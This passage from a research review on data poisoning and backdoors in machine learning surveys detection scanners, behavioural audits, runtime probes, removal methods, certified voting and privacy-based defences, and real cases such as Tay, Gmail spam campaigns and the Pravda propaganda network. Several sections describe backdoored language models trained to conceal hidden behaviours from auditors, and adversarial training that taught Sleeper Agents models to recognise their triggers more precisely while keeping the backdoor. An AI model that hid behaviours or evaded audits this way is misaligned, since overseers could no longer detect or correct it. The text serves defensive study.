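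Detectors that worked in one domain seldom worked in another. Those built for image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial work each time the domain changed. This is one of the programme's more discouraging results, because the organisers had hoped the rounds would lead to general solutions. Reese and colleagues call the problem unsolved for large language models.

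Later work shows that weight analysis can succeed on some language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) uses a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary from the parameters alone, with no reference set. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. However, both models in that test had only a few hundred million parameters, and an attacker who adapted to the method reduced its success to 0 of 16 without weakening the backdoor.

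That evasion required control over how the model was trained. An outsider who can only plant data lacks that control, so the method may work better against data poisoning than against a dishonest supplier. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on models as large as those companies use.

### A scanner for language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that doesn't have to search through every possible trigger. It starts by extracting poisoned training data from the model itself.

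Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models in this study memorised the poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers gave a model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, it often wrote out a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this prompt with 510 settings for how the model picks its words, then collects the strings that recur most often in the output.

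It next checks which strings affect the model as a trigger would. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed an unusual pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Tokens in a trigger drew mainly on one another, while the rest of the prompt largely ignored them. A trigger also made the model's answer less random and very different from its normal answer. The scanner combines these signals in a score, averaged over several ordinary prompts:

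score = a × (attention from the prompt to the string) + b × (randomness of the answer) + c × (log-probability of the normal answer)

The constants a, b and c set the weight of each signal, and a low score is suspicious. The scanner takes the ten lowest-scoring strings, adds each to a set of test prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

A detection method doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers.

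The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters:

| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that produces a fixed sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that produces insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

Two rival scanners found fewer of the same models, and one of them worked only when the researchers told it the planted output. The new scanner missed models either because the trigger never appeared among the recurring strings or because other strings scored lower than the trigger.

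These results are promising, but the tests were narrow. All 41 models in the first row had the same backdoor with the same trigger, although the underlying models and training methods varied. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20 percent, the scanner would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all thirteen (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). A rate that high would be a problem for a public site with thousands of models, most of them presumably clean.

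Microsoft lists several limits of the scanner. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model offered only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same output, and it may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, and that they didn't study triggers that depend on context. The last step also needs a test suited to the behaviour the backdoor causes. For insecure code, the researchers used a program that looks for security flaws, but a backdoor that distorts summaries would need a different test.

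The researchers who tested the scanner assumed throughout that the attacker had planted the backdoor by fine-tuning. An outsider's web pages normally enter during pretraining, and the model then trains on a great deal of other text. It may not memorise 250 pretraining documents nearly as well as fine-tuning data, so it is not yet known how well the scanner detects backdoors from poisoned web pages.

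A later test suggests that triggers based on meaning could be a problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to a subject and a tone instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. That text did stand out when the researchers compared the suspect model's internal values with another model's. The test covered only the idea behind the scanner's first step, with one backdoor.

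Reese and colleagues also analyzed attention in a poisoned version of Llama-2. When the trigger was present, the model's harmful answer drew heavily on it. This is compatible with Bullwinkel and colleagues' pattern, although that pattern concerns the prompt, not the answer. But the analysis used only one request, with and without the trigger. It also added up the attention paid to the trigger's seven tokens, which raises the trigger's total compared with a single-token word.

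### Audits of a model's behaviour and internal workings

An auditor can also investigate a model more broadly, by questioning it, examining its internal values, or both. Several audits since 2025 have used models in which researchers had hidden a behaviour, so that they could check the auditor's answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest collection, 56 language models with different hidden behaviours. The researchers trained many of these models not to disclose their hidden behaviour.

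The auditor was an AI agent with various tools for investigating each model. It did best with black-box tools, which only send prompts and read the answers. The most effective of these used other language models to write a wide range of prompts. Tools that look inside the model sometimes helped, but less. This is encouraging for customers who can't access the parameters, although a wide range of prompts is more likely to reveal a general tendency than a backdoor triggered by one rare string.

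The training method made a large difference to how easily a model could be audited. Models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against detection made auditing harder still. Poisoning by an outsider who plants web pages is closer to the easier case, because only the developer or the supplier of the finished model can train it to evade detection.

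Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt that mentions a certain year. They assumed the auditor already knew the harmful action and wanted to find its trigger. They searched for changes to the model's internal values that would produce the action, then compared those changes with features whose meaning was known. This recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones, even though the auditor knew far more than a real one usually would.

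Another idea is to train a poisoned model to identify its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a form of reinforcement learning that does this by teaching the model to reason about its behaviour. The defender can then block the trigger or use it to repair the model.

### Watching the running system

Checks on a running system have one advantage over a scan because the backdoor works only when the trigger is in the input, where the check can examine it. STRIP, a method that Reese and colleagues summarise, blends an incoming picture with several others, which normally makes the model's predictions less confident. If the model keeps giving the same confident answer, something in the picture may be overriding everything else. Wang and colleagues proposed a filter that blocks inputs that activate the same neurons as a reconstructed trigger, but it works only if the trigger has been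 successfully reconstructed.

For text, Layek and colleagues describe earlier filters that remove any word that sharply raises the input's perplexity. These filters can catch a meaningless string, but probably not the ordinary triggers that worked best in Hu and colleagues' agents.

A monitor can also read the values a model computes internally. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment with probes, simple classifiers trained on those values. The probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that in more than 99 percent of random pairs of one misbehaving and one harmless case, the misbehaving case scored higher. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. However, some of the probes worked after training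 on general contrasts that contained no trigger. Even these probes can detect a backdoor only when someone uses it.

The researchers had built the models in that experiment themselves, and not every backdoor is so visible. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model whose makers had planted, during pretraining, a harmless trigger that switches its output from English to French. A probe for language still classified the text as English through the middle and later layers, because the model carried the trigger's signal in a form unrelated to how it normally represents language. A monitor that looks for the wrong property can therefore miss a backdoor.

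Restricting what an agent can do protects users even if every detector fails. An agent without permission to delete files can't carry out a planted instruction to delete them. If it needs a person's approval to send data outside the company, that person has a chance to stop a leak. These limits make the agent less useful, and they don't help when the harmful output looks like normal work. For example, a coding agent must be allowed to write code, and insecure code may pass a quick review.

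### Removing a backdoor

Discarding a model found to have a backdoor is often impractical because it may have cost a great deal to train. TrojAI therefore added rounds on removing backdoors in 2024, first for image classifiers and then for language models. The organisers also saw removal as a way around the limits on detection that Goldwasser and colleagues had proved, since a developer could in principle clean a model without knowing whether it had a backdoor.

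In *Fine-Pruning*, an early attempt to find the neurons responsible, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) switched off neurons that did little on clean inputs, on the theory that some of them only recognised the trigger. They also tried retraining the model on clean data. Neither method was enough alone, so they combined the two. When Wang and colleagues applied fine-pruning to a traffic-sign model, its normal performance fell rapidly. In their own alternative, the developer adds the reconstructed trigger to correctly labelled pictures and trains the model to ignore it.

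A developer who doesn't know the trigger can try to provoke bad behaviour and train against it, but this method, called adversarial training, can backfire. Reese and colleagues report that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, it sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The models then behaved well in more of the developer's tests while keeping the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that a variant that disturbs the model's internal values instead of its prompts improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

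Loose triggers help a scanner, but they also make it harder to confirm a repair. If several strings can activate a backdoor, a model that no longer responds to one of them may still respond to another. Reese and colleagues conclude that the methods they tested can reduce the threat, but that nobody knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance, or how to be certain that it is gone. A developer who still has the training data and can identify the poison can remove the backdoor more reliably by deleting the poisoned data and retraining. This takes hours for a small image classifier, but for a large language model it means repeating the most expensive part of development.

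## Can a model be trained so that a few bad examples do little harm?

Filters miss some planted examples, and developers often can't tell whether they have fully repaired a model. They can also assume that some of the training data is bad and choose a training method that limits the damage. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1960s, long before the first known poisoning attack.

### Averages that resist planted values

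Suppose nine thermometer readings are 10 and someone plants a tenth reading of 1,000. The mean is (9 × 10 + 1,000) ÷ 10 = 109, but the median, the middle value, is still 10. A larger false reading would move the mean further but not the median. Robust statistics is the study of methods that, like the median, give nearly the right answer when part of the data is wrong.

The usual contamination model, from the statistician Peter Huber, assumes that a share η of the data comes from an attacker and the rest from an honest source. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) also describes a stronger attacker, who sees the honest data first and then chooses which share η of it to replace. Someone who publishes web pages is closer to Huber's attacker, because they can add data but can't delete anyone else's.

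An attacker can still shift the median. If the honest readings follow a bell curve and the attacker adds enough huge readings to make up 10 percent of the total, the overall median falls at the 55.6th percentile of the honest readings (0.5 ÷ 0.9), which is about 0.14 standard deviations too high. Making the planted readings larger doesn't increase this error, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it if the attacker's share stays at 10 percent.

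The problem is much harder when each example consists of thousands of numbers, as a picture does. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain why in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. If an example has d independent numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, honest examples typically lie about √d from the centre, which is 100 when d is 10,000. An attacker who places 1 percent of the examples at distance 100, all in the same direction, moves the mean by 0.01 × 100 = 1, although no planted example is unusually far out. Taking the median of each number separately can also produce an error that grows with √d. A more sophisticated median avoids this, but computing it is NP-hard. According to Kamath, every method before 2016 either took impractically long or became less accurate as d grew.

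Two research groups solved this in 2016. Planted examples that lie in random directions largely cancel out, so an algorithm only has to deal with those that push the same way. These increase the variance in that direction, from 1 to about 100 in the example above. Like Tran and colleagues' method for cleaning picture datasets, the algorithm removes or down-weights extreme examples along the direction with the most variance, but it repeats this until no direction has unusually high variance. The remaining error depends on the attacker's share of the data and hardly at all on the number of dimensions.

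These guarantees require assumptions about the honest data, for example that its variance is limited in every direction. A developer can't easily check such an assumption for text from the web. Even if the average is accurate, a model trained on the data can still get particular questions wrong.

### How much malicious data a learner can tolerate

Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, extended the theory of machine learning to malicious errors. In this model, each training example has a fixed chance of being false, and an adversary who knows the correct rule and has unlimited computing power chooses the false ones. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to almost any learning problem. A learner that aims for an error rate below e cannot in general succeed if the malicious share of the data is

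e ÷ (1 + e)

or more. For an error rate of 10 percent, the limit is 0.1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9 percent.

The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. Suppose a spam filter must get fewer than 10 percent of spam messages wrong, and fewer than 10 percent of legitimate ones. Either lottery messages are spam and invoices are legitimate, or the reverse:

| | Honest spam | Planted with the label "spam" | Honest legitimate mail | Planted with the label "legitimate" |
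|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery messages are spam | 90 obvious, 10 lottery | 10 invoices | 90 personal, 10 invoices | 10 lottery |
| Invoices are spam | 90 obvious, 10 invoices | 10 lottery | 90 personal, 10 lottery | 10 invoices |

In both cases, the training set contains the same 220 messages with the same labels, and 20 of them (9.1 percent) are planted. The filter will miss its target in at least one case, however it classifies lottery messages and invoices. More data in the same proportions wouldn't help. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, a learner also needs more and more examples as the malicious share approaches the limit.

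Random errors are much less harmful. Kearns and Li cite earlier work showing that, for some kinds of rule, an efficient algorithm can learn even if nearly half the labels are wrong at random. Malicious errors can do far more harm when a learner sees examples of only one class. If it has to work out which of n conditions must all hold, the share of malicious examples it can tolerate is below e ÷ (n − 1), where e is the target error. With 101 candidate conditions and a target error of 10 percent, that bound is 0.1 percent. Polygraph's simplest worm signatures were rules of this kind, built from the strings that all the suspicious samples shared.

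In Kearns and Li's basic model, the adversary can corrupt only randomly selected examples. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare this adversary with one who chooses which examples to corrupt. They find that the effect of this choice differs greatly between algorithms that must work on any distribution of data and those designed for one known distribution.

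The 9 percent limit is a worst case. A real spam filter may tolerate more, because its honest data may not support two equally plausible rules and its attacker won't know everything. But a filter isn't automatically safe below the limit. Kearns and Li show that a learner can succeed with a malicious share below e ÷ 4, or 2.5 percent here, by choosing a rule that contradicts as few training examples as possible. This method needs enough data, and finding the rule may take impractically long.

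A limit on the average error also says very little about backdoors, because a backdoor hardly changes the average.

### Certified defences by voting

A certified defence protects individual predictions. It is a training method with a proof that an attacker who alters no more than a stated number of training examples cannot change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced one that works with any type of model:

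1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of, say, 100 parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding one example doesn't move the others.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. All 100 models vote on each new input, and the most popular answer wins.

Suppose 70 models vote "spam" and 30 vote "legitimate". A planted message ends up in only one part, so it can affect only one model. The proof assumes the worst, which is that this one message gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. Each vote the attacker changes takes one from the 70 and adds one to the 30, so the gap of 40 shrinks by two. After 19 changed votes, "spam" still wins by 51 to 49. A twentieth would produce a tie, which could go either way:

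(70 − 30 − 1) ÷ 2 = 19.5, rounded down to 19

This limit counts examples that the attacker adds or removes. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version from one part of the data and may add the new version to another. The same vote therefore withstands 19 added examples but only nine altered ones.

The guarantee holds even if the training data is already poisoned. If the vote is 70 to 30 for "spam", no set of 19 planted examples can have made "spam" win. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data. But each guarantee applies to one input, so a safe vote on an ordinary message doesn't guarantee a safe vote on the same message with a trigger added.

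Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of pictures. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half the test pictures are still both correctly classified and certified:

| Dataset | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (60,000) | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
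| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs (39,209) | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The method works well for digits because a model can learn a fair amount about them from 20 or 50 examples. On CIFAR-10, it loses a lot of accuracy in exchange for protection against nine planted pictures, while most of the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier used 50 or more. Splitting the data into more parts raises the maximum guarantee, which is half the number of models, but leaves each model with less data. With 1,000 parts, each model trains on about 50 pictures, and the vote is wrong more than half the time.

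Splitting the training data lowers accuracy much less if the attacker can change only labels, as a dishonest crowd worker can. Each model can then learn features from all the pictures and take only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89.0 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and for half of the pictures its answer would stay correct even if 392 training labels were changed.

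Later methods try to get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models in a structured way. Further gains may be limited, however. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of bad examples any method can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If so, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible.

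The guarantee covers only a limited number of bad examples, so an attacker who can plant thousands may exceed it. A developer who knows where the data came from could put everything from one website or account into the same part, so that the limit applies to websites or accounts instead. The attacker would then need many of them, which costs more but, as with comment spam, is quite feasible.

### Voting on a language model's words

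Applying this to pretraining would severely limit the size of each model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To guarantee an answer against that many, a developer would need at least 501 models, all in agreement. Splitting the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in those experiments 501 ways would leave about 520 million tokens for each model. At the experiments' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for only 26 million parameters.

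Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied voting to fine-tuning and preference training instead. In text generation, unlike classification, changing one token can change everything after it, so in their basic method the models vote on each token in turn.

Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish between preventing any change to an answer and preventing a particular harmful answer. Suppose 100 models split 40, 30 and 30 between three harmless words. Changing five votes could make another harmless word win, but a harmful word that starts with no votes would need at least 25 to tie for first place. The guarantee against a particular harmful answer can therefore be much stronger than the guarantee against any change.

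In the largest test, researchers trained an agent to choose the right software tool for a task. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a model with 1 billion parameters on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to make the agent produce a different valid tool call. The models' combined vote was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, because the 500 models had to run one after another. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Retraining only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

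The guarantees were weaker for preference training, where they used only 20 models. These are the shares of prompts for which the first token of the answer provably could not change:

| Model | Plain vote, 1 change | Plain vote, 9 changes | Run-off, 1 change | Run-off, 9 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6% | 45.5% | 100% | 62.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3% | 9.6% | 100% | 42.4% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8% | 22.5% | 100% | 53.9% |

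Even with a second-round run-off between the two leading answers, the guarantee against nine changes covered, on average, only about the first token of an answer. Known attacks on preference data use hundreds of false comparisons.

Voting may still help against attacks too large for the proof to cover, because a real planted example rarely gives the attacker control of a whole model. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of the preference data with a published attack built around a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. Across three models, four targets and two settings for how randomly the models pick words, the attack succeeded 1 to 49 percent of the time against a single model and at most 6 percent against the vote. They didn't test poison designed to beat the voting.

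All the models in such a vote are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. If the pretrained model has a backdoor, they may all inherit it, and the guarantee covers only poisoning of the fine-tuning data.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Researchers introduced differential privacy in 2006 to stop a published result from revealing too much about any one person in the data. It does this by limiting how much one example can affect the result, which also limits what a planted example can do. Kamath gives the standard definition. For any two datasets that differ in one example, and any set of possible outcomes,

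P(outcome with one dataset) ≤ exp(ε) × P(outcome with the other) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give a stricter limit. The probabilities come from random noise that the algorithm adds on purpose.

Suppose the algorithm in the thermometer example counts any reading above 20 as 20 and any below 0 as 0. The planted 1,000 then raises the mean of the ten readings only to 11. One reading can never move the mean by more than 20 ÷ 10 = 2, so adding random noise of about that size to the mean hides the reading's effect. That much noise makes a mean of ten readings too inaccurate to be useful, but with 10,000 readings, a single reading can move the mean by only 0.002, so the noise can be tiny. A developer can train a neural network in a similar way by limiting how far each example moves the parameters and adding noise to every training step, though this usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

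Suppose training on clean data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing some harmful behaviour, ε is 0.1 and δ is zero. One planted example can raise that chance to at most 1.1 in 1,000, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7 in 1,000. For a hundred examples, the chance could be multiplied by up to exp(10), or about 22,000, so the guarantee no longer limits it. Kamath notes that the protection is meaningful for up to about 1 ÷ ε changed examples. To cover 250 documents, ε would have to be about 0.004, which requires far more noise.

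Robust statistics can tolerate a fixed share of bad data, but only if the clean data meets certain statistical assumptions. Differential privacy doesn't need those assumptions, but it protects against only a limited number of bad examples, no matter how large the dataset is.

Researchers have developed ways to fine-tune large language models with differential privacy, including LMO-DP, which the survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) cites. A developer who uses such a method for privacy also gets some protection against poisoning. The amount of protection depends on whether the method limits the influence of each document or of each contributor. If the limit applies to each document, someone who contributes 250 documents is allowed 250 times as much influence, so a developer worried about poisoning would want to apply the limit to each contributor.

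## Has data poisoning happened outside the laboratory?

Outsiders have been feeding false data to deployed machine learning systems for well over a decade. The clearest cases involve systems that keep learning from their users, such as spam filters. The evidence on language models is weaker. Most incidents that journalists call poisoning changed what a chatbot retrieved from the web to answer questions, without changing the trained model.

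### Systems that learn from their users

A recommender system suggests films or products to a customer based on what others have rated or viewed. Anyone who opens enough fake accounts can promote or bury an item, which researchers call a shilling attack. Manipulation may explain why Amazon recommended a sex manual in 2002 to people looking at a book by the televangelist Pat Robertson. Amazon told CNET that hundreds of customers had visited both pages, but it isn't clear whether they did so as a prank. Most measurements of these attacks come from simulations. In 2004, Lam and Riedl added fake profiles to ratings from the film site MovieLens and found that algorithms that compare customers were easier to manipulate than those that compare films.

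Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and said it would learn from its conversations. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, blaming a coordinated attack. Tay is probably the most famous example of data poisoning, but it is a doubtful one because it would also repeat a phrase if a user asked it to, which requires no learning. Microsoft didn't say in its public apology how many of the messages came from learning and how many from repetition.

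Gmail provides better evidence. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described groups of spammers who reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam". They were trying to put false labels into the data Google uses to train its filter. Google saw at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein didn't say whether the campaigns made the filter worse.

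The most serious accusation against a company came in August 2015, when Reuters, citing two unnamed former employees, reported that the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky Lab had secretly tricked its rivals' products into treating harmless files as malware. Staff had allegedly altered common files to look malicious and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service through which antivirus companies share suspicious files. Kaspersky denied this, but somebody had certainly been doing it. A Microsoft research director told Reuters that his team had found thousands of altered files after Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined a piece of printer software in 2013, but he didn't say who was responsible.

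Kaspersky publicly showed how easily false malware labels spread between antivirus companies. It labelled ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal, and within a week and a half as many as 14 other companies were flagging them too. The companies were copying one another's verdicts, so a single false label could reach many products.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Kremlin articles in many languages. The French agency Viginum traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. The sites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet most of their pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. Many researchers have concluded that the articles are meant for AI systems and call this tactic "LLM grooming".

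In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the Moscow-based network had spread since 2022. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33 percent of answers, debunked them in 48 percent, and were inconclusive in 18 percent.

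Seven weeks later, a team at the universities of Manchester and Bern got a very different result. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions, eight times each. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8 percent), but only four of these used the site to support the claim.

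Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only the propaganda. All 34 citations fit this pattern. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of them, and questions that the team had modelled on specific Pravda stories produced the other 20. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no citations in 96 answers.

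The two teams also disagree about what makes a fair question. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full questions or scoring rules, and that it used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard answers critics in general that some users do ask loaded questions, and that propagandists use chatbots too. It adds that repeating an audit later will give different results because fact-checks have appeared in the meantime. That is a good defence of its monthly audits of new claims, but a weaker one of the March 2025 audit, which included stories up to three years old.

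The Manchester and Bern figure is also rough, since 416 answers to 13 questions contain much less information than answers to 416 different questions. The two explanations overlap, because a network that invents a story nobody else covers has created a data void and filled it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create voids on purpose. They expected successful grooming to produce citations across all kinds of question, but a network that works through search results would mostly succeed on narrow topics, where it has little competition. Their results are therefore good evidence that the network hasn't changed chatbots' answers about the war in general, but they don't rule out deliberate manipulation of answers on obscure topics.

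Neither audit shows whether the network changed a trained model. The chatbots could search the web, and a link to a Pravda site in an answer suggests that the chatbot found the site through a search. Sadeghi and Blachez describe the target as the chatbots' "retrieved data", although they refer to infection in their headline.

### Why later audits still disagree

NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24 percent on claims from the Pravda network, counting non-responses as well as false answers. That is down from about 52 percent in March, if that month's inconclusive answers also count as failures. The questions may have been different, so the chatbots didn't necessarily improve that much.

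Several larger or more specialised audits followed in 2026:

- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, describe a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine. They collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models.
- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a joint test with NewsGuard, which put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots.
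- The British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and now under EU and US sanctions. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, describes the results.
- The Global Disinformation Index chose only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, with 128 scored answers from each.

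| Audit | Subject of the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives and general news about Ukraine | Under 10% of answers matched a Kremlin narrative, even on questions about those narratives |
| Demos, as reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 16.6% served the group's aims, and another 30.9% didn't mention the sanctions |
| NPR | 15 recent falsehoods from three countries | About 75% fully debunked the falsehood |
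| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim |

These audits measured different things. Repeating a claim can be harmless if the answer says that nobody has confirmed it. GDI found that Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60 percent of the answers that repeated it, and that Mistral did so in only 20 percent. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 percent of all scored answers (0.70 × 0.28), and Mistral in about 34 percent (0.71 × 0.48). Even these lower figures are well above the rate that Greene and Shapiro measured, as one would expect if chatbots do badly mainly where reliable sources are missing.

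The wording of a question also matters. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) tested 300 queries in five languages and found Russian state-attributed content in 18 percent of the answers. Nearly a quarter of the queries designed to elicit pro-Russian views returned such content, compared with just over 10 percent of neutral ones.

The products tested also matter. OpenAI told Euronews that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral drew a similar distinction between its raw models and its finished assistant. NPR tested the public chatbots, which were less likely to leave a falsehood unchallenged than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

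Blocking known propaganda sites from retrieval may not be enough. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, those sites turned up in the searches for 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Copies of the same claim on other sites may be part of the reason. Miller reports in *AI Manipulation* that the models in the Demos test cited the fake human rights group's content through 437 different links, which made one source look like many.

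### Has propaganda reached training data?

Some data poisoning has happened outside the laboratory. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched the Common Crawl archive for propaganda. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

To see whether such pages get into a model, the researchers also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, had memorised any articles. They gave it an article's opening sentence and checked whether it could write the rest. It reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Pravda network,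 because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

Incidental details of web design also affected what Common Crawl captured. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Its pages load their text with a script, so Common Crawl stored empty pages. The same happened with most of the advertisements that Graf and colleagues examined. Press releases on the same sites used plain HTML, and the Llama model had memorised at least one.

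The evidence doesn't support DFRLab's confidence that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers. The 40,000 pages far exceed the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but unlike a backdoor's trigger, the war in Ukraine is also covered in a vast amount of ordinary text. Dilution should therefore weaken the propaganda on well-covered subjects but protect much less against a story that appears nowhere else. A model can also memorise an article without asserting its claims when a user asks about them.

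Developers can remove known sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. Excluding a site doesn't remove its claims where other people have repeated them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites, and Wikipedia is in almost every pretraining dataset.

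### Ordinary state media

The best evidence that text from governments changes trained models concerns ordinary state media, most of which wasn't written to influence models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this "institutional influence" in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. The text enters models the same way poisoned data does, but data poisoning in the strict sense requires intent.

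Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset, and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that closely matched text from Chinese state-coordinated media. These made up 1.64 percent of the dataset's Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24 percent.

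They then tested whether such text can change a model. They continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an older Meta model, on state media articles and asked it about Chinese politics. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80 percent of comparisons. The test probably overstates the effect the same articles would have in a normal training run, because they came last and in concentrated form.

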